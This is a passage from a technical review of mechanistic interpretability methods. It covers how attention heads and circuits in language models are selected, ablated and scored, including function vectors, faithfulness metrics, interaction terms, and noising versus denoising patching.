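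However, the published numbers are averages over very different prompts. The total effect averaged 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. A few prompts with large effects can raise the joint average far more than the average of the sums, so we can't tell from the two averages how much the neurons actually interact.

### Function vectors

Top-k selection also led to one of the better-known results about groups of heads. A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For instance, it continues "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They used the following procedure for GPT-J, which has 448 heads.

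1. For each task, run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. Record the change in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Average this change over prompts and tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest values.
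5. For a given task, add up the average outputs of these ten heads. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model.

Steps 1 to 4 are top-k selection by denoising effect, except that they patch in an average activation instead of one from a matched prompt. Steps 5 and 6 test the ten heads as a group. Todd and colleagues measured accuracy on six tasks, using only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples.

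| Added to GPT-J | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of the whole residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector from ten heads | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The function vector does much better than the average of the whole stream, especially without examples, so the selection helps. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a function vector built from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8% when the prompt contained no examples.

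These results are good evidence that the top-ranked heads together carry enough information to trigger the task, but weaker evidence that they are the best ten heads or the only ten that would work. Step 6 inserts a fixed sum at one layer, whereas patching the ten heads together would change each head in its own layer, and those changes would affect the computation in the layers in between.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the selection by removing the heads instead. They compared heads that had high function-vector scores to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Many researchers had considered induction heads the main cause of in-context learning. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking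 and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores.

Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads also hurt more than removing random heads, but overlap between the two kinds could explain some of that damage, because the two scores are correlated. The top 2% of heads on one list typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so longer lists shared more heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as it did when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

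A large effect from ablating the top of a ranking therefore doesn't establish that the ranked property is responsible. The results also depended on the output measure. Some earlier work had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters.

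Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, selected heads without patching. They looked for heads that represent a concept, such as "opposite", in the same way whatever the form of the prompt. Their prompts were open-ended questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and ranked heads by how well this similarity matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. In four Llama and Qwen models, the top 20 heads in this ranking and the top 20 in a ranking based on patching had at most four heads in common.

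The two groups of heads also had different effects when Opiełka and colleagues summed each group's outputs into a vector and inserted it into new prompts. In one test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". Without a vector, the model's first choice was the beginning of a French word, and "sweet" had a probability of 2%. The vector from the patching-selected heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it was computed from open-ended English prompts, but it mostly promoted French words when computed from French prompts and an opening bracket when computed from multiple-choice prompts. The vector from the similarity-selected heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. Across concepts, however, it generally had smaller effects than the patching-based vector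 when the prompt formats matched, and it did very little on prompts without examples.

Single-patch scores seem to pick out the heads that most directly produce the answer, which may not be the heads that represent the concept most consistently. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, rank heads by how far their outputs depart from what their average attention between tokens would predict, which takes one forward pass and no patching. They report that function vectors built from these departures transfer to new prompts about as accurately as those from patching-based selection. If that holds up, good performance by a top-k group isn't strong evidence for the single-patch ranking used to choose it, since a quite different ranking can do as well.

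### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a finished circuit in their IOI study. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when a researcher mean-ablates everything outside the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be the same quantity for the full model. Writing $C\setminus K$ for the circuit after also ablating the components in a set $K$, and $M\setminus K$ for the full model with only $K$ ablated, the tests are:

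- Faithfulness: $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

The 26-head IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

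A circuit can easily score well on faithfulness alone while leaving out important parts. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and only some of the early heads. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit (lower is better). But the simpler circuit failed the completeness test. When they removed some of its heads from both the circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did, because it still had the backup heads.

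Completeness is the hardest of the three to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, removed whole groups such as all the induction heads, and ran a greedy search for the worst case. Their circuit did well on the first two tests, but the greedy search found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. They took this as a sign that the circuit was still incomplete.

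The minimality test includes the set $K$ because components can be redundant. In the three-head example, removing A from the full set lowers the metric by only 0.1, since B carries the same information. Removing A after B has been removed lowers it by 3.0. A test that removed only one component at a time would reject both A and B. Wang and colleagues found a suitable $K$ for every head in their circuit, although for some heads the resulting change was small.

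None of the three tests shows whether the model also uses the same heads for other tasks.

### How the ablation changes the score

All three tests depend on how the researcher ablates the components outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined published circuits, including the one for IOI, and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly unimportant details. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

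To test a proposed circuit, the researcher has to choose, for example, whether to ablate whole heads or single edges. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, even those that aren't in the circuit. Ablating edges can remove those connections too, so it is a stricter test of the same circuit. The researcher also has to choose whether to ablate a head at every token position or only at the positions where the circuit doesn't use it, and whether to use zero, mean or resample ablation.

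The replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to do. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe an IOI prompt whose corrupted version replaces one of the names with a random one. A circuit tested this way has to prefer the correct name over a random name, which is a different task from picking the indirect object over the subject.

The order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

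### Scores above 100%

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from which GIM's results came, was a response to this lack of standards. It specifies one corrupted version of each prompt, and defines faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing gets 0, and one with the same logit difference as the full model gets 1.

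The faithfulness ratio can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out harmful components. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the fully ablated model's is 0. If ablating the negative head L10H7 raises the difference by 1.25, then the circuit containing every component except L10H7 has a logit difference of 4.81 and a faithfulness of 135%. Because this circuit outperforms the model on the task, it is a less accurate description of the model.

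Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers often use faithfulness without settling whether a circuit should include only helpful components or harmful ones too. Some studies even select components by absolute effect and then judge the circuit by performance. MIB therefore has two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

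$C_k$ is the circuit a method selects when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used these scores, recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour.

Averaging over sizes keeps a method from scoring well through a lucky choice of threshold. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. To compare methods that select different kinds of components, MIB counts a whole node as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a fraction of those edges proportional to its share of the node's output.

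If $A$ is the area where the faithfulness curve lies above 1, and $B$ is the area between the curve and 1 where it lies below, then:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=1+A-B,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=A+B$$

Suppose $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 10% of the edges, continues to 1.4 at 20% and 1.6 at 50%, and returns to 1 for the full model. Then $A$ is 0.32 and $B$ is 0.05, so CPR is 1.27 and CMD is 0.37. When the circuit outperforms the full model, CPR improves and CMD worsens by the same amount.

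Exact edge patching's CPR of 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2 small means that its circuits recovered more than twice the full model's logit difference, on average across all sizes. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.30, worse than the 1.0 they would get if they recovered nothing at any size below the full model. A researcher who wants a low CMD has to include the harmful edges too, usually by ranking edges by absolute score.

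Edin and colleagues object that CMD can then penalise a method for correctly identifying a strongly negative component. The method ranks that component near the top, so even the smallest circuits include it and perform poorly, and their low faithfulness raises the CMD. The objection is convincing for small circuits, where a few negative heads can outweigh the helpful ones. In larger circuits, leaving out the negative heads also raises the CMD, because the circuit then performs better than the full model.

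Both scores also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the interval, while those with less than 10% make up only a tenth. Most published circuits have less than 10% of the edges (ACDC's has 68 of 32,000), so a method could have an excellent CPR and still do badly at the sizes researchers can examine by hand.

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so faithfulness scores can't show whether a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check whether a method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. This check is more direct, but a model trained to follow a chosen design may have less of the redundancy that makes A and B hard to tell apart in the three-head example.

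## When does the combined effect equal the sum of the single effects?

If single effects added up, a researcher could find the best ten heads by taking the ten with the largest scores, and predict the effect of removing any group without running the experiment. Whether they add up depends on how the components are connected, how much the clean and corrupted prompts differ, and which scale the researcher uses to measure the output.

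### Additivity and pairwise interaction

Suppose a researcher runs the clean prompt and gives every component in a set $S$ its corrupted activation. Write $Y(S)$ for the resulting output, usually a logit difference, and $Y(\varnothing)$ for the output with nothing patched. The joint effect of the set is the fall in the output:

$$E(S)=Y(\varnothing)-Y(S)$$

For a single component, this is the noising effect. The effects are additive if, for every set $S$, the joint effect equals the sum of the members' single effects. For two components A and B, the interaction is whatever the sum leaves over:

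$$I(A,B)=E(A,B)-E(A)-E(B)$$

Suppose patching A alone lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and patching B alone lowers it by 0.8. If patching both lowers it by 1.8, the interaction is zero. If the joint reduction is only 1.3, the interaction is −0.5 and the effects are sub-additive. If it is 2.6, the interaction is +0.8 and the effects are super-additive. The interaction also equals the change in either component's effect when the other is already patched. In the super-additive case, patching A first doubles B's effect from 0.8 to 1.6.

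The sign of the interaction is easy to misread. If a behavior requires both heads, patching one does all the damage and patching the second adds nothing, so the interaction is negative even though the heads work together. If either head is enough on its own, patching one does little and patching both does a lot, so the interaction is positive. The sign also depends on the direction of the experiment. If the researcher starts with both heads patched and restores them one at a time, the same four outputs give an interaction of the same size with the opposite sign.

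Even when the combined effect of a large group of components equals the sum of their single effects, the components may still interact strongly, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. This weakens the evidence from Vig and colleagues that heads work mostly independently, which came from comparing the combined effect with the sum for all the heads.

### The expansion over all subsets

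With three or more components, there can also be interactions that no pair shows. For any non-empty set $T$ with $|T|$ members, define:

$$I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,E(S)$$

The joint effect of $T$ itself gets a plus sign, the sets with one member fewer get a minus, the sets with two fewer get a plus, and so on. For one component, $I$ is just the single effect. For two, it is the pairwise interaction above. For three, it is:

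$$I(A,B,C)=E(A,B,C)-E(A,B)-E(A,C)-E(B,C)+E(A)+E(B)+E(C)$$

Each single effect is added back because the triple contains it only once, but subtracting the three pairs removes it twice.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that these terms account for the whole joint effect of a set $C$:

$$E(C)=\sum_{i\in C}E(\{i\})+\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq C\\|T|\ge 2}}I(T)$$

Writing the interactions in terms of the outputs $Y$ puts an extra minus sign in front of the definition. The formula follows from substituting this definition and counting how often each subset $S$ of $C$ appears. If $C$ has $k$ more members than $S$, the sets between them contribute alternating signs that add up to $(1-1)^k$. This is zero unless $k=0$, so everything cancels except the effect of $C$ itself.

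This step is called Möbius inversion. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) uses it to define interactions between a model's inputs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply it to ablated components, using the full list of logits instead of a single output measure. The formula holds for any quantity that depends on a set, so it can show how many interactions there could be, but not whether those in a real model are large.

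| Components | Single effects | Pairs | Triples | Larger groups | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 848 | 1,023 |
| 144 | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> |

A researcher can measure every combination of heads within a set of ten, and every pair among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not every combination of all 144. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) covers all 45 pairs among ten heads of the IOI circuit. It gives each pair separate values for redundancy and synergy, which could cancel in a single net figure. Three heads with very small single effects, L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, had substantial pair effects. The experiment's use of mean ablation may explain part of this, since L4H11 ranks seventh of all the heads under exact patching from corrupted prompts.

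### Three heads that can replace each other

Measuring pairs isn't always enough. Three heads, P, Q and R, might each carry the same information to a later part of the model, which works normally as long as at least one of them is intact.

| Heads patched | Logit difference | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| Any one | 3.0 | 0 |
| Any two | 3.0 | 0 |
| All three | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Each head has a single effect of zero and each pair has a joint effect of zero, so every pairwise interaction is also zero. The three-way interaction is 3 − 0 + 0 = 3, which is the whole behaviour. A researcher who tested every head and every pair would conclude that none of the three matters. With ten such heads, every test on nine or fewer would show zero effect.

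P has the same single and pair effects as a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove a related result for scores taken from the intact model. A dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on those three quantities can distinguish them. The difference appears only after the researcher removes the components that the backup replaces.

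They also show that this kind of conditional test captures many interactions at once. The effect of a component $u$ after the removal of a set $S$, minus its ordinary single effect, equals the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$:

$$\big[E(S\cup\{u\})-E(S)\big]-E(\{u\})=\sum_{\varnothing\ne R\subseteq S}I(R\cup\{u\})$$

In the example, R's effect rises from 0 to 3 when P and Q are removed, so a single comparison reveals the three-way interaction. But the researcher has to know or guess that P and Q should be removed together.

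It is unclear how common such cases are. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that large interactions among many parts of an input usually come with large interactions among fewer of those parts. They masked parts of the input in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and identified the largest interactions. On average, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one part from these interactions were also among the largest.

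Butler and colleagues measure interactions by averaging over every combination of kept and removed parts, rather than starting from the intact model. By this measure, the three-head example follows their pattern perfectly, with the single, pair and three-way terms all the same size. If P and Q are each missing half the time, both are missing a quarter of the time. In those cases, removing R causes a 3-point drop, so its average effect is 0.75 points. Averaging over combinations, as Shapley values also do, can therefore detect heads that look useless when the rest of the model is intact. The finding by Butler and colleagues doesn't make it safe to test only single heads and pairs in an otherwise intact model, and they didn't show the pattern for attention heads.

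### How the output scale creates interactions

Two components can interact on one output scale and not on another. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens only, so that the probability of the right one depends on the logit difference $d$:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Restoring either of two heads alone adds 2 to the logit difference, and restoring both adds 4. The effects are additive on the logit scale from any starting point, but on the probability scale, how the combined effect compares with the sum depends on the starting logit difference.

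| Starting logit difference | Rise in probability from one head | Sum for two heads | Rise from both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | +0.28 |

From 0, the first head raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, so the second can add at most 0.12. From −4, the first head raises it only from 0.02 to 0.12, and the second then raises it to 0.50. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might call the same two heads redundant on one prompt, independent on another and synergistic on a third. The middle row also shows that a zero interaction doesn't prove the scale is linear, because the curve bends upward below 0 and downward above it, and here the two bends cancel.

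The problem is worse for measures that change in jumps, such as accuracy. Accuracy stays the same until the right answer overtakes the others, so two heads might each leave the answer wrong on their own but together make it right. Butler and colleagues used accuracy to study heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, were much stronger in late layers than in early ones. Some of this pattern may come from using accuracy as the measure, and they didn't report the same analysis with logits.

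Crediting the components in order always divides a change in probability into parts that add up to the total. From −4, the first head would get 0.10 and the second 0.38, for a total of 0.48. *IG-Lens* (2026) does something similar for layers. Each layer's share is what it adds beyond the previous one, and the shares sum exactly to the total change. But these shares aren't single effects, because they depend on the order. Reversing the two heads would swap their scores, although the heads are identical.

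Heimersheim and Nanda advise measuring patching effects in logits partly for this reason, and say most of these effects are additive on that scale. They base this on experience and don't report a test. They mention one exception, a component whose output depends on the logit difference that earlier components have produced.

### Where interactions remain on the logit scale

If every component wrote straight to the final residual stream and nothing rescaled the result, effects on the logits would always add up, because the stream is a sum of what the components write. The complication is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each attention layer, before each MLP layer and before the logits. It subtracts the stream's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies by learned weights $\gamma$. With $c_i$ for the output of component $i$, shifted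 to have a mean of zero, and $w_r$ for the row for token $r$ in the matrix that turns the stream into logits, the logit is, up to a constant:

$$\ell_r=\sum_i\frac{w_r\cdot(\gamma\odot c_i)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. Researchers often read each component's term in this sum as its direct contribution to the logit. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that the standard deviation $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function of the whole stream, so the usual workaround is to treat it as a constant. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also does this, keeping $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run. Fixing $\sigma$ gives the right logits for that run, but it is no longer exact when a researcher removes components, because $\sigma$ then changes for everything that remains.

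In a simplified example, two heads each write 3 units in the direction that favours "Mary" over "John", and the rest of the stream contributes 4 units at right angles to that direction. The model then divides the total by its length.

- With both heads, the result is $6/\sqrt{6^2+4^2}=0.83$.
- With one head, it is $3/\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=0.60$.
- With neither, it is 0.

Removing either head alone has an effect of 0.23, but removing both has an effect of 0.83, far more than the 0.46 sum of the single effects. When one head is removed, the residual stream has a smaller norm, so the normalisation scales up the other head's output. Two heads can interact this way even if they are in the last layer and no other component uses their output.

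Components in different layers also interact when a later one reads an earlier one's output. Suppose head A contributes 1 point to the logit difference directly, and a later head B reads A's output and contributes another 2 points. Patching A removes 3 points, since B loses its input. Patching B removes 2, and patching both removes 3. The single effects sum to 5 because both include the 2 points that A contributes through B, so the interaction is −2.

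The interaction arises even though everything in this example is linear, because patching replaces B's output with a fixed value, so B no longer responds to A. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how much of an exposure's effect passes through each of several intermediate causes. If one of those causes influences another, the separately estimated shares can total more than 100%.

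The IOI circuit has many such chains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate token, induction or previous token head that supplies its information. The strongest was −0.50, between L5H5 and L8H6, whose single effects are 1.08 and 1.21. Path patching avoids this double counting when it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, but it then leaves out the head's effects through other heads.

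Attention also creates interactions, because a head multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by the information it copies. Suppose one earlier head supplies a factor of 2 and another a factor of 3, so the product is 6. Setting either factor to zero lowers the product by 6, so the single effects sum to 12, but setting both to zero also lowers it by only 6.

The softmax inside the head can instead make the combined effect larger than the sum of the single effects. Suppose two earlier heads each add 3 to the attention score for "Mary", making it 6 higher than the score for the only other position. Patching one of them lowers the attention weight on "Mary" from 0.998 to 0.953, a fall of 0.045. Patching both lowers it to 0.5, a fall of 0.498, which is more than five times the sum of the single effects. Measuring the output in logits doesn't remove this interaction, because this softmax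 comes before the logits.

An MLP neuron can make the combined effect smaller or larger than the sum of the single effects. Take a neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise (GPT-2 uses a smoother version). If its input is $a+b-1$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, it outputs 1. Patching either $a$ or $b$ to zero turns it off, so also patching the other changes nothing. Now suppose the neuron pushes towards the wrong answer and its input is $1-a-b$. Either signal alone keeps it off, so patching one has no effect, but patching both turns it on and harms the answer.

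*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives a similar list of effects that a head's direct contribution misses. Normalisation changes the contribution's size, later heads can amplify or cancel it, and an MLP layer can turn a signal that doesn't yet favour the answer into one that does. The paper treats the first two effects as linear in the head's output, so a learned linear correction could in principle handle them, but not the effect of the MLP layers. This seems too optimistic for patching, because the first two effects are linear only while the normalisation scale and the later heads' attention weights keep their original values, and a patch can change both.

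Different kinds of components can also interact. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the joint effect of ablating one head and one MLP layer with the sum of their single effects, and found a relative gap of 0.124 on an IOI example with "Mary" and "John".

### When interactions vanish

For two components that don't read each other's output, such as two heads in the same layer, the interaction is zero under any of three conditions:

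- One of the components has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing.
- No later nonlinear operation combines the two changes, so the output is one function of the first change plus another function of the second.
- The later computation is linear over the range that the patches cover.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove these conditions for a single component and the information that bypasses it in the residual stream, and the same algebra applies to two heads in one layer. The example with A and B shows that these conditions are not enough for a chain, where the single effects add up only if nothing that affects the output passes from one component through the other.

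The second condition can hold almost exactly in artificial models. Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between any component and the rest of the model. Researchers test circuit discovery methods on these models because they know the true circuit. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on the test but badly on a real language model, where every component's output goes through the same normalisation.

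In a real model, the third condition is the more useful one, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Halving the change in each component roughly halves the single effects, but it cuts two-way interactions to about a quarter and three-way interactions to about an eighth. In the probability example, which starts from a logit difference of −4, two heads that each add 2 have a joint effect 138% larger than the sum of their single effects. If each head adds 0.2 instead, the joint effect is only about 11% larger.

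Prompts that differ very little usually produce small changes in activations, which bring the model closer to this regime. Vig and colleagues changed only "she" to "he" in their attention-head experiments, which may be one reason they found the heads' single effects so close to additive. Smaller changes don't help with chains. In the example with A and B, halving the changes halves both the single effects and the double counting, so the sum is too large by the same proportion.

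A small change to the prompt also reveals less. For example, swapping the two names in an IOI prompt hides the induction heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring, to learn what each component responds to, and a wide range of changes when confirming a circuit. This advice is sensible, but a researcher who follows it scores the heads when their effects are closer to additive than they will be when the researcher tests the circuit.

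## Why do corrupting and restoring a component rank the heads differently?

A head's noising effect is the difference it makes while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and its denoising effect is the difference it makes while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. If the head's influence depends on the other components' activations, the two effects differ, and the head can rank differently on each.

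### Two heads joined by AND, OR or addition

Suppose a later component reads from heads A and B, and the behaviour accounts for 2 points of logit difference. The later component might need both heads (AND), need only one of them (OR), or add their outputs.

| Head A | Head B | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 2 | 1 |
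| clean | clean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Noising starts from the bottom row and denoising from the top row. A and B are interchangeable here, so one column is enough for both single effects.

| Arrangement | Noising one head | Noising both | Denoising one head | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who uses only noising misses both heads in the OR arrangement, and one who uses only denoising misses both in the AND arrangement. The joint effect is 2 in every case, so it doesn't distinguish the arrangements.

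Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising detects the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words. Denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace". Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation reflects clean versions of everything before it. They therefore say that a successful denoising patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising finds the components that belong to it.

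They suggest that AND arrangements occur in real models when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR arrangements when one head can back up another. But dependence alone doesn't produce the AND pattern. A chain behaves like an AND gate when the later component also needs something that is still corrupted, as the neuron needs "Peace". In the earlier chain, where head A contributes 1 point directly and 2 more through head B, noising and denoising give the same single effects, 3 for A and 2 for B. These don't add up to the joint effect, so agreement between noising and denoising is not evidence that single effects add up.

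Large gaps between the two directions also occur outside small models and invented circuits. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches whole attention layers on 71 prompt pairs. Layer 24 has the largest average effect, with a noising score of about 0.56 and a much lower denoising score. The paper concludes that this layer is more necessary than sufficient, as one would expect of a component in an AND arrangement.

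### Using both directions to sort connections

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement to work out how components combine. They patch edges instead of whole heads, and they call a set of edges into the same component a gate. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find a circuit by noising.
2. Find a circuit with about the same number of edges by denoising.
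3. Label the edges that occur only in the noising circuit AND, those that occur only in the denoising circuit OR, and those that occur in both ADDER, their name for addition.

The circuits need to be about the same size. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, it leaves out edges whose effects simply add, and the procedure mislabels them as AND. If it is much larger, the procedure mislabels some of these edges as OR.

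Chen and colleagues first compared ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EdgePruning, which trains a mask over all the edges together. They tested these discovery methods on a one-layer model with two heads that each output 1. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, combined the outputs. For an input sum $x$, the AND gate computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and the OR gate computed $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The table shows how many of the two edges each method found.

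| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EdgePruning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three methods found both edges of an ADDER gate with both noising and denoising. For an OR gate under noising, ACDC keeps only the edge it tests last, because it has already removed the other. EAP scores each edge with the other intact, so it gives both a score of zero.

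Chen and colleagues then labelled edges in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI) and removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges changed the output probabilities about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Both results fit the labels. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weaker evidence for the label, because an edge is labelled OR only if noising didn't select it.

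The labels also match the heads' known roles fairly well. AND gates mostly combined edges from different functional groups. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR gates mostly combined edges from the same group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers' contributions to the output formed an ADDER gate.

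The labels don't show how common each arrangement is in GPT-2 small, because the proportions depend on the discovery method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges.

### What combining the directions improves

The arrangement also affects which tests a circuit passes. To be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how much performance drops, which is simpler than Wang and colleagues' test over all subsets. The smallest circuit that passes this simpler test has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit found by noising can therefore be faithful even though the model can still do the task without it.

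Chen and colleagues add the noising and denoising effects together to find all three kinds of edge. In their version of ACDC, for instance, an edge is unimportant only if the sum of the two changes is below the threshold. They tested this on IOI, the task of choosing a later year, and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits found this way damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP.

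The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. With ACDC, pairs of 5,000-edge IOI circuits found by noising alone differed on 127 more edges than combined pairs did. With EdgePruning, the gap was about 510 edges. With EAP it was only about 15, as expected if most of the variation comes from choosing arbitrarily between OR edges.

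Faithfulness improved much less. On average, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. With EAP, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a general gain in faithfulness, their contribution is mainly theoretical.

Some of the same researchers later used the labels in *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to decide which parts of a model to fine-tune so that it loses harmful knowledge but keeps other abilities. They simplify the ADDER gates to OR in the circuit they want to remove and to AND in the one they want to keep.

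A weakness of the labels is that they turn two continuous effects into one of three categories. An edge with a noising effect of 1.0 and a denoising effect of 0.4 could be labeled AND or ADDER, depending on how large the researcher allows the circuits to be. The gap between the effects also reflects everything else that differs between the two prompts, not only the other edges into the same component.

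### The difference between the two effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an account that doesn't require gates. They divide what reaches the residual stream at a given point into the output of a component $M$ and everything that bypasses it. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream entering its layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. Write $Y(m,b)$ for the logit difference, with $m=1$ if the component is clean, $b=1$ if the bypass is clean, and 0 for corrupted. Four runs cover all the combinations:

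- $Y(1,1)$ is the ordinary clean run.
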